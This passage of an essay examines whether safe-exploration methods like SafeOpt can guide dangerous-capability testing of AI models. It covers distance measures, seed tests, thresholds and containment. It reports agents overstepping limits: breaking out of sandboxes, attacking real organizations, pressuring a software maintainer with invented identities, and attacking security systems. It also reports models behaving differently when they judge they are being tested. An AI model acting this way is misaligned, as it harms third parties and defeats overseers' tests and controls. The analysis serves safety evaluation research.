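Other conditions are harder to put on a scale. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes elicitation efforts that range from limited to state of the art. An evaluator could number the steps in between, but the steps may not be equal. Going from no network access to a short list of approved downloads, for example, is surely a smaller change than going from that list to the whole internet. To vary several conditions at once, the evaluator also has to decide how changes in different conditions compare, such as by counting one extra agent as much as a doubling of run length. SafeOpt can't provide this comparison because it takes the distance as given.

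Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes measuring the distance between two sequences of actions that an agent takes in the world by their difference in length. Once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk, agents may take T actions before a human has to step in. He suggests counting only actions that affect something outside the agent, such as calls to other software, and not each word it generates while reasoning.

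For models, the usual distance is training compute, the number of calculations used in training. In Osogami's example, experience has shown that models trained with up to 10²⁴ operations carry very low risk, so regulators accept models up to 10²⁵, one step further on a logarithmic scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a related practice. Because developers can't run evaluations constantly, they set a safety buffer in "effective compute" or in months, and look for test results that indicate a model is still at least that far from a dangerous capability. Developers also compare models by their test scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of checking whether a new model does consistently worse on biology tests than an older one that its developer judged safe enough to release.

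These measures can give different results for the same two models. Two models released six months apart, for example, may have used the same amount of compute but have very different biology scores. Osogami concedes that training compute is a poor guide when a new technique achieves the same ability with much less compute, or when an agent does most of its reasoning after training.

The two kinds of exploration also differ in practice. An evaluator who varies the conditions can return to an earlier setting or try one halfway between two others. A developer can query a model halfway between last year's and this year's only if someone has trained it, although versions saved during training fill some of the gap. Once a more capable model exists, somebody might also steal or misuse it before any test takes place, and exploring the tests safely doesn't reduce that risk.

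A certificate applies to a pair (m, c) of model and protocol. Running last year's protocol on this year's model is therefore a new query, even though it looks like the same test. Its distance from the old query is the distance between the two models.

### Why a capability score is not a safety function

A capability score measures what a model can do, while the safety function measures whether a particular run does harm. A model that gets a perfect score on a hacking test harms nobody if its computer has no network connection, but a weaker model with open internet access might do a lot of damage.

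Roughly, the chance that a run does harm is the product of three factors:

chance that the agent tries something harmful × chance that it succeeds if it tries × chance that containment lets the effects out

Capability mainly affects the middle factor. The first depends on the model's tendencies, or *propensity*, and the last on the test environment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the subject in a similar way in its *Risk Report* (2026), with separate claims about its models' covert capabilities, their misalignment and the measures that limit the damage. Tendencies also affect the score itself. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured tendencies such as risk aversion and found that they lead to predictable differences in performance between models with similar abilities.

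A more capable model can therefore be safer to test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for the company's Opus 5.5. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the bug-finding results of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. But in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

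Those rates mostly reflect tendency because the sandbox was weak, so they can serve as the chance of trying in the formula. If attempts succeed 10% of the time for Mythos 5 and 20% of the time for Mythos 5.2, and containment fails 1% of the time, the chance of harm per run is about 0.039% for Mythos 5 and 0.006% for Mythos 5.2. The newer model's risk is lower because the drop in its chance of trying outweighs the assumed gain in capability.

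The size of that fall is uncertain. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity suggested it was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Part of the improvement in the sandbox could be good behaviour under observation, so the safety function might be lower for a run that the model takes to be real.

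AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case where greater capability came with a more dangerous test. In July 2026, AISI set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. To find the limits of what the models could do, the testers allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the worst of these, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

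Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5. Those nine were 21% of the model's 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. If the safety function is the share of runs that stayed within bounds, its value on this challenge is 0.79 for Mythos 5, 0.97 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.00 for the other five. AISI had judged the conditions c acceptable for earlier models m, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

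In a later post, AISI (2026) argued that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This means pushing the last factor in the formula towards zero so that the other two hardly matter. The aim is sensible, but it can make a test less informative. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools for the task, and an agent without those tools may score lower for reasons unrelated to its skill.

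### Can an evaluator learn about danger from the safe side?

SafeOpt stays above the safety threshold and estimates how the margin varies, but an evaluator often wants to know whether a model has already passed a dangerous level of capability.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a mathematical model of this task. They arrange tests along a single scale of danger, y. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the AI system passes a test, so it is a lower bound on the true level y_t. If the system has passed a threshold y\*, the chance that the evaluators fail to notice is

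exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with u running from y\* to y_t

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. With a sensitivity of 2 per unit everywhere, evaluators would miss a system half a unit past the threshold 37% of the time, and one that is 1.5 units past it 5% of the time.

The integral covers only levels above the threshold. If evaluators have no tests there, r is zero over the whole range and they are certain to miss the crossing, however many tests they run below it. Bova and colleagues do not model the harm a test might do. If passing a test above y\* always meant doing serious harm, SafeOpt would rule out the only tests that could detect the crossing.

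Testing for a dangerous capability often doesn't require an unsafe query, because a harmless task can call for the same skill. The software flaws that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered were already public. Finding them takes much of the skill that an attacker would need to find new ones, but the test doesn't reveal any new flaws. *Safety Cases* (2024) similarly proposes safe "proxy tasks" that reflect whether an AI system could develop a bioweapon. With a good proxy, an evaluator can test for capability beyond the dangerous level and still have a large safety margin.

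Success on a proxy is fairly easy to interpret, since a model that passes a range of them has shown the skill, but failure is harder to interpret. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that failing a proxy rules out the dangerous task only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. An AI system acting on its own might take a route that no human would, and never need the skill that the proxy tests. *Safety Cases* adds that developers would also have to show that the model still fails after further training on the proxy, that such training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will not learn the task while it is in use.

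There are also dangers for which a good proxy may not exist:

- **The danger comes from a combination of abilities.** *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that testing each property separately can understate or overstate the risk, because abilities may reinforce each other. A model might pass every component of a self-replication test and fail to put them together, or make up for a weak component with a strong one.
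- **The evaluator wants to know what the model does when the stakes are real.** Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-ran the AISI challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, as it had in the original incident. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence all the same. Good behaviour there is weaker evidence, since a model may act differently when it believes the targets are real.
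- **The test requires someone to build the dangerous thing.** The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asks how anyone could test a detector for abilities that would let an AI disempower humans without first creating some of those abilities.

In such cases, SafeOpt can still give a warning. In the four-barrier example, the evaluators learn that the agent can break three barriers in 64 hours, but they never find out whether it could break the fourth in 128 hours. The shrinking margin may be enough for a developer who follows the practice of safety buffers and intends to stop well short of the danger, but a government that has to decide whether a model is already past the danger threshold would want more information.

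### The argument for transfer

Osogami comes closest to applying safe exploration to AI systems in general. In an appendix, he assumes an unknown function that determines which systems are acceptable, a Lipschitz limit on how fast that function changes, and a starting set of systems that experience has shown to be acceptable by a wide margin. People then use a slightly different system for a while, and if it behaves well enough, they add it to the set. He describes this as similar in spirit to safe exploration. But his subject is which agents may operate, and he considers any testing for existential risks in real environments dangerous.

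*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a low-compute substitute model to choose which examples to test, much as Bayesian optimization uses a Gaussian process to choose queries. The aim is to estimate performance from fewer labelled examples, and the method sets no safety limit on which examples can be chosen.

Nobody appears to have published a method that applies safe exploration to dangerous capability evaluations themselves. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction of what anyone proposing one would have to claim.

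1. Evaluators know that some tests of the system are safe before running them.
2. They can state the safety constraint, and can measure how far each test stays from breaking it.
3. Danger changes by no more than a known amount between similar tests.
4. The evaluators see violations and shrinking margins in time to act on them.
5. The tested system does not change during the search or react to it.
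6. The remaining chance of failure is acceptable.

Evaluators can therefore test a near-threshold model by starting from the known safe tests and expanding step by step. This lets them learn how the model's safety margin varies across the reachable set, at an acceptable risk of causing severe harm.

In the four-barrier example, the three premises together let the safe-set rule certify longer runs from shorter ones. Premise 1 provides the initial one-hour run, without which the rule has nothing to extend. Premise 2 provides the count of four intact barriers and the threshold of one. Premise 3 says that each doubling of run length breaks at most one barrier, so the three spare barriers allow three doublings. If a doubling could break any number of barriers, a clean one-hour run would be no evidence about a two-hour run.

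Premise 4 keeps the barrier counts accurate. Suppose the evaluators overlook one of the two broken barriers in the 32-hour run. They then count three intact barriers instead of two, and the rule certifies a 128-hour run, in which the last barrier might fail. The evaluators also have to detect a breach before the next run starts, because finding it in the logs a week later can't prevent a run that has already finished.

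Premise 5 lets an old result support a new test. If the agents learned from each run, or held back in short runs and tried harder in long ones, the count from the eight-hour run would no longer bound what could happen in 32 hours.

Premise 6 is about whether to go ahead at all. To decide, the evaluators have to add SafeOpt's δ to their own doubts about the other five premises and judge whether the total is acceptable given the worst possible outcome.

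Premises 3 and 5 mean different things for the two kinds of exploration. When evaluators vary the conditions for one model, premise 5 requires the model to stay the same, and premise 3 limits the effect of adding time, tools or agents. When they test a series of models, the system changes by design, so premise 5 can require only that each model stays fixed while under test and does not react to the search. Premise 3 then has to cover every change from one model to the next, including changes in tendency like the one between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

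## Whether there is a safe starting point and a constraint that can be stated

The physicians who used StageOpt could say from experience that a few stimulation patterns were safe, and the drone's engineers could state a limit on its rotation speed. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument likewise require AI evaluators to have tests that they know are safe before running them and a measurable limit that no test may break.

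Some safe test always exists. An evaluator can give a model ten exam questions on a computer with no network connection, and very little can go wrong. But SafeOpt certifies only queries near a seed, and an exam is very different from an eight-hour run by an agent with hacking tools. A useful seed must satisfy the safety constraint with a margin and be close enough to the informative tests for the safe set to expand to them.

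### Where a seed set could come from

Evaluators could start by repeating tests that weaker models, such as last year's, went through without incident. But running any of these tests on a new model is a new query, so even the first run is outside the seed set.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say that developers' safety plans rely on such steps. After each evaluation, the developer assumes that a certain amount of further scaling is safe, and evaluates again before reaching that limit. This resembles SafeOpt's expansion, with scaling as the distance. It works only if easier "precursor" abilities appear before the dangerous ones, early enough for evaluators to notice them. That order is plausible for some abilities. *Declare and Justify* gives the example of programming, where a model will probably manage basic tasks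 before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a common cause could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time, and that nobody has a method for ruling this out.

Isolation gives a seed whose safety depends more on the testers' equipment than on the model. If nothing the model does can leave the machine, a run does no outside harm however capable the model is. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments and restricted network access in August 2026, when it suspected that its Astra model was close to a dangerous level of hacking skill, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But the seed is safe only if the isolation holds, and agents had escaped from one of OpenAI's test environments in July. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’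 Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of models reaching real organizations during evaluations. A short isolated run by one agent is probably the best seed available for a powerful model, because it gives less opportunity to find a flaw in the isolation than a long run by hundreds of agents.

Harmless proxy tasks are the remaining candidate. They are safe if the task stays harmless when the model carries it out, but it may not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Because these flaws were already public, the test should not have revealed any new ones, but Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attack. OpenAI is reporting them to V8's maintainers and mentions no resulting harm.

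### The inability argument

If a model cannot do the harmful thing at all, every test of it is safe. Safety researchers call this reasoning an *inability argument*, and *Safety Cases* sets out its standard form. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways users or the AI could cause an unacceptable outcome if every restriction were removed. It then shows that the model fails proxy tasks for those strategies, even after being trained on the tasks. The argument also requires the red team to be about as good at thinking up strategies as the users and the AI.

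*Safety case template for frontier AI* applies this to hacking, starting from the easiest attacks because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Developers would have to show, for example, that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". They might do this by showing that it scores no higher than an apprentice on tasks that involve finding vulnerabilities.

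The argument is most convincing for the models that least need safe exploration. If it succeeds, the seed set contains every query on the list and there is nothing left to explore, and if it fails, it contributes no seeds.

Gathering the evidence is also awkward because the evaluators have to train the model in the dangerous skill. For a model near the threshold, this training is one of the riskiest queries they could make, and it needs its own safe starting point.

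A model may also fail a test because of how the testers ran it rather than because it lacks the capability. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited a common type of memory flaw in only 5% of cases. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better method for working through the problem, and its success rate rose to 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it was allowed several. An evaluator who had relied on the 5% result to accept a query as safe would have badly underestimated what the model could already do.

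Even with perfect elicitation, the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability stops holding as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on inability and that later ones would argue instead that developers could keep dangerous capabilities from causing unacceptable harm. For hacking, that change came in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, the highest in its safety framework. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

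At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, even for models the company never plans to release. In the earlier formula, the chance that the model succeeds if it tries is no longer close to zero, so safety depends on whether it tries and whether containment holds. To assess whether it tries, OpenAI used tests modelled on the July incident, in which agents could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's tendencies, but it does not show that Astra is unable to attack.

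A narrower claim of inability can stay true for longer. In the four-barrier example, the one-hour run is a seed if the agent cannot break all four barriers within an hour, even if it could in a week. Evaluators can support such a claim with experience of similar models and knowledge of the barriers. But it too will stop being true as models improve. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, a finding cited in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

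### A starting dose that was calculated to be safe

Medicine has faced the same problem for much longer, because every new drug has a first human dose. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases.

*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes how the company chose the dose. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. The company expected humans to respond similarly because it believed that the CD28 receptor was identical in monkeys and humans where the antibody binds. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose. Within minutes their T cells began releasing large amounts of inflammatory signals. All six went into intensive care with several organs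 failing. The British regulator found no fault in the drug's manufacture and attributed the reactions to an unexpected biological effect.

The margin of 500 was a margin in dose. Each query in this case is a pair, a species and a dose, and TeGenero had tried many doses in monkeys but none in humans. It did not know how much lower a dose had to be to make up for the change of species. AI evaluators do something similar when they test a new model more gently than the last one, with shorter runs and fewer tools. They choose more cautious conditions c, but they have not measured the effect of moving from one model m to the next.

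Several explanations appeared afterwards. Attarwala cites a later finding that the receptor's binding site differs by up to 4% between the monkeys and humans. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the reaction to how the receptor is distributed among human T cells, and *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers underestimated the role of the antibody's other end. Levels of some immune signals had risen moderately in the monkeys after treatment, but nobody took this as a sign of what would happen in people.

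European regulators then changed how trials begin. According to *Beyond Body Weight*, researchers testing high-risk biological drugs must now base the first dose on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in humans, rather than on a fraction of what animals tolerated. They also test the drug on human tissue and give it to one volunteer before the others. In the 2006 trial, the last volunteer received the drug after the first had begun to react.

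Evaluators could copy these rules by starting a new model in conditions where it can hardly affect anything, rather than in a scaled-down version of the conditions that suited its predecessor, and by running a single agent before many. Such rules reduce the danger of the first query but don't remove it. Regulators revised the European guideline after a volunteer died in France in 2016, in a trial of a drug when related drugs had already been through several trials, as *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* records.

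### Thresholds in company frameworks

SafeOpt also needs a measured quantity and a minimum value that the quantity must not fall below. AI companies' safety frameworks are the obvious place to look for both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of these frameworks.

Most of these thresholds are in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking by finding and building working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human involvement. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet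 know about.) OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Two careful evaluators with the same test results could easily disagree about what counts as "significantly" or "many".

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy defined capability levels and committed it to pause if it could not put the matching safeguards in place in time. The current version calls for a strong argument from developers that the risk is low, but does not specify in advance what the argument must contain. OpenAI has been rewriting its own framework since August (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

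One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, is defined with numbers. The threshold is met if a model could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of that automation. If AI normally improved ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would make that 81-fold. This definition is much easier to argue about than "significantly", but its second condition is a trend over years, which a single test run cannot measure.

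*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The grades were based on published commitments, so a company with precise internal limits could still have scored badly.

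*Safety case template for frontier AI* deliberately sets a qualitative limit on overall risk, because nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably and a number would give a false impression of rigour. This is a fair defence of the frameworks' use of words, but SafeOpt requires a numerical limit.

### Scores, uplift and harm

A threshold can apply to a test score, to how much the model helps a person, or to actual harm.

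Benchmark scores are the easiest to obtain. METR found that the policies of xAI and Magic rely heavily on them, unlike those of most other developers. But a capability score is not a safety function, and it can reach its maximum. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so that test can't measure any further improvement.

*Uplift* is the difference a model makes to what people can do. Researchers measure it by giving the model to one group and only the internet to another. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with the model would have. However, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing a series of steps. Whether a model exceeds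 an uplift threshold may therefore depend on which step researchers measure. These trials also take far longer than a benchmark, so uplift is a poor quantity to check after every query.

The aim is to prevent harm, but evaluators can count harm only after it happens, so a safe explorer has to rely on a graded measure such as the barrier count.

Evaluators can state a constraint for keeping tests safe more precisely than the frameworks suggest. Companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so they have to judge what anyone could do with it. A constraint on a test run only has to cover what that run does. "The run must not affect any system outside the test environment" is far more precise than "significantly help", and evaluators can state it without knowing about bioweapons or terrorists.

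### Harms that nobody listed

A constraint protects only against the failures it covers. The drone's engineers learned this when it crashed before they had limited its rotation. With AI, many more things could go wrong, and people know a much smaller share of them.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* says that experts can list conventional cyberattacks from experience, but that developers may be unable to foresee attacks unlike any seen before. It suggests watching for these after release. That may be reasonable for a product that the developer can withdraw, but a safe explorer has to prevent the first violation. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may find routes its evaluators would never consider, since it learns from very different data. Their example is a language model that also trains on genetic sequences and notices a biological threat that humans have missed.

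The frameworks' own definitions raise this difficulty. In 2025 OpenAI defined its Critical level as capability that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", and nobody can list unprecedented pathways in advance. Most of the 12 companies in the review scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that most organizations do not systematically list even the foreseeable ways their systems could be misused.

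A defender of safe exploration could reply that evaluators can certify many constraints at once, as SafeOpt-MC does, and can define some of them broadly, without listing specific harms.

Evaluators can certify many constraints, but each needs its own measurements and its own limit on how fast it can change, and a seed has to satisfy all of them. The chances of failure can also add up. With ten constraints and a 1% chance of failure on each, the chance that at least one fails may be as high as 10%. To keep the total at 1%, the evaluators could allow each constraint a 0.1% chance of failure, but that would widen the confidence intervals and shrink the safe set. They can also only add constraints that somebody has thought of.

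A better reply is to make the constraint broad. If the model can't contact any outside system, it can't attack a hospital, copy itself to a rented server or trick a stranger into helping, and the evaluators don't have to imagine any of these in advance. OpenAI already trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

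The rule replaces the list of harms, but to enforce and measure it, evaluators need a list of exits, which are all the routes by which the model's actions could reach the outside, including approved downloads, shared servers and flaws in the isolation software. This list is shorter than the list of harms and covers equipment the evaluators own, so they can inspect that equipment and pay others to attack it. The list can still be incomplete, and a missing exit also makes the measured margin wrong, because the evaluators will count four intact barriers while the model bypasses them all. An automatic stop doesn't solve this, since it begins only after the model has made contact.

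Some harms can also arise without outside contact. When Astra found two unknown flaws in V8, it created a danger without contacting anyone, because the test records now contained instructions for two new attacks, which a thief or a careless employee could have released. A rule against outside contact therefore needs a second rule about what people may do with the results, and that rule requires some of the judgement about harm that the first one avoided.

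A broad constraint rules out informative tests along with harmful ones. CSIS notes that safe tests cannot, and should not, perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. For example, an evaluator who forbids all contact with outside systems cannot observe how an agent behaves toward them.

### Which tests meet both premises

Testers can most easily find a safe starting point and state a constraint when they control everything the model can affect. Both become harder as a test depends more on real people or real networks.

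| Kind of test | Is there a safe start? | Can evaluators state the constraint? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and simple tasks without tools | Yes | Yes, but there is little danger to explore |
| Hacking tasks in isolation | Probably: a short run by one agent, if the isolation is sound | Yes: no outside contact, plus rules for handling any new flaws |
| Trials of how much a model helps people | Yes, with harmless materials and supervision | Partly: organizers can limit what participants make, but not what they later do with what they learn |
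| Agent runs with internet access | Doubtful for a near-threshold model, since the main support is the record of weaker models | Only roughly, because evaluators must separate permitted contact from harmful contact |
| Attempts at real self-proliferation | No, for a near-threshold model | Yes: no copy may run outside the testers' control |

The constraint in the last row is clear, but it rules out the result that would show the model has the ability. Evaluators can still test the component skills separately, as RepliBench does, and stop before combining them on real systems.

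## Whether small changes to an AI test make only small changes in danger

A short isolated run is a useful seed only if something limits how much more dangerous the next test can be. Premise 3 supplies that limit. Evaluators need one limit for changing the model and another for changing the test conditions. As in SafeOpt, if they set a limit too low, they can certify an unsafe test as safe.

### Testing after every fourfold increase

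Some AI companies have implicitly relied on such a limit. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, called for dangerous capability evaluations after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2024 aimed for them after every sixfold increase. Both companies also planned tests every three months to catch gains from further training of an existing model.

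Effective compute counts a better algorithm as if it were extra computing power, so a developer that needs only a third as much compute for an equally good model has tripled its effective compute with the same chips. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, better algorithms alone would cover a fourfold interval in effective compute in about 15 months.

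Anthropic's policy resembles SafeOpt's safe-set rule, with distance measured in doublings of effective compute. Suppose a test shows that a model is a margin m below the dangerous level, and each doubling uses up at most L of that margin. The developer can then safely continue for m/L doublings. The policy's fourfold interval between tests is two doublings, so it assumes that L is at most m/2. Anthropic left some room for error, since it wanted its tests to give a warning about sixfold in effective compute (2.6 doublings) before the dangerous level. But SafeOpt takes shorter steps as the measured margin shrinks, while the policy's interval stayed the same.

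Barnett and Thiergart describe what happens if the gap between the warning signs and the dangerous ability is narrower than the developer expected. If abilities grew twice as fast per doubling as Anthropic assumed, the sixfold buffer would be only about 2.4-fold. A model could then show no warning signs at one test and be past the dangerous level by the next.

### Compute, loss and time as distances

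By late 2026, Anthropic was arguing that raw compute is a poor measure of how far apart two models are. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the July 2026 evaluation incident outside the rules, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

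Effective compute is meant to solve this problem, but the amount of compute an algorithm saves can depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a new model design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Suppose a developer retests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If it measured the design only in small runs, it would count the design as about a fifteenth of the way to the next test on a log scale, when at full scale the design is enough to require one. Davidson guesses that companies re-measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which would catch much of the error.

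The training data matter too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. They measured these gains on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The gains could well differ for other abilities, so an evaluator worried about hacking needs the figures for hacking.

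In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using *pretraining loss*, which avoids this conversion. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after only the first stage of training, so lower is better. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics.

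Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems. The table shows how much that stage can add. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the comparison in the first row, and Radar Digital reports the other two.

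| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o3 | About the same | 127 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

The scores come from slightly different test configurations, so small differences mean little, but a 22-point difference is large. It also rules out loss as SafeOpt's only measure of distance. An evaluator who used loss alone would treat o3 and GPT-4o as the same query, with zero distance between them, and the Lipschitz condition requires queries at zero distance to have equal values, however large L is.

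In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over to the leading companies' models. If it does, roughly half of progress does not show up in loss.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on loss but describe how it could fail. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinitely bad loss, since it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. A limit might also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities, because developers would keep discovering better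 algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit ended or one company broke it, capabilities could catch up very quickly, and the last model before the jump would be a poor guide to the first one after it.

Elapsed time is the other common measure of how much an AI could have changed, but the rate of progress can itself change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures, excluding an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. An improvement of 0.02 used to take 11 months and now takes about seven weeks. A yearly limit derived from 2022 to 2025 would have been based on more than three years of data and still been wrong by a factor of seven.

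There are some doubts about this figure. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but allows that it is possible. Capability scores did not speed up as much, as Radar Digital notes, but they did speed up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it covered as in the two before, with the change in April 2024.

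Lewis (2026) objects more generally in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but ten points on a benchmark may be a small improvement near the bottom and a large one near the top. Whether a step in capability counts as small therefore depends on the scale. Suppose danger rises slowly up to a score of 80 and steeply after that. An evaluator could stretch the top of the scale until the steep part looked gradual, and the Lipschitz condition would then hold with a modest L. But the evaluator would already have to know where danger rises steeply to know how far to stretch the scale.

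Anthropic's proposal does not rely on a single scale. According to Radar Digital, it would give outside evaluators access to the company's processes and combine evaluations of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models they do themselves. This is a sensible way to decide when to slow down, but SafeOpt's rule cannot use it because it does not define a distance between two models.

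### The same model in a different test setup

Evaluators who keep one model and change only the conditions avoid comparing models but still have to compare *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it can remember between steps and which tools it can call.

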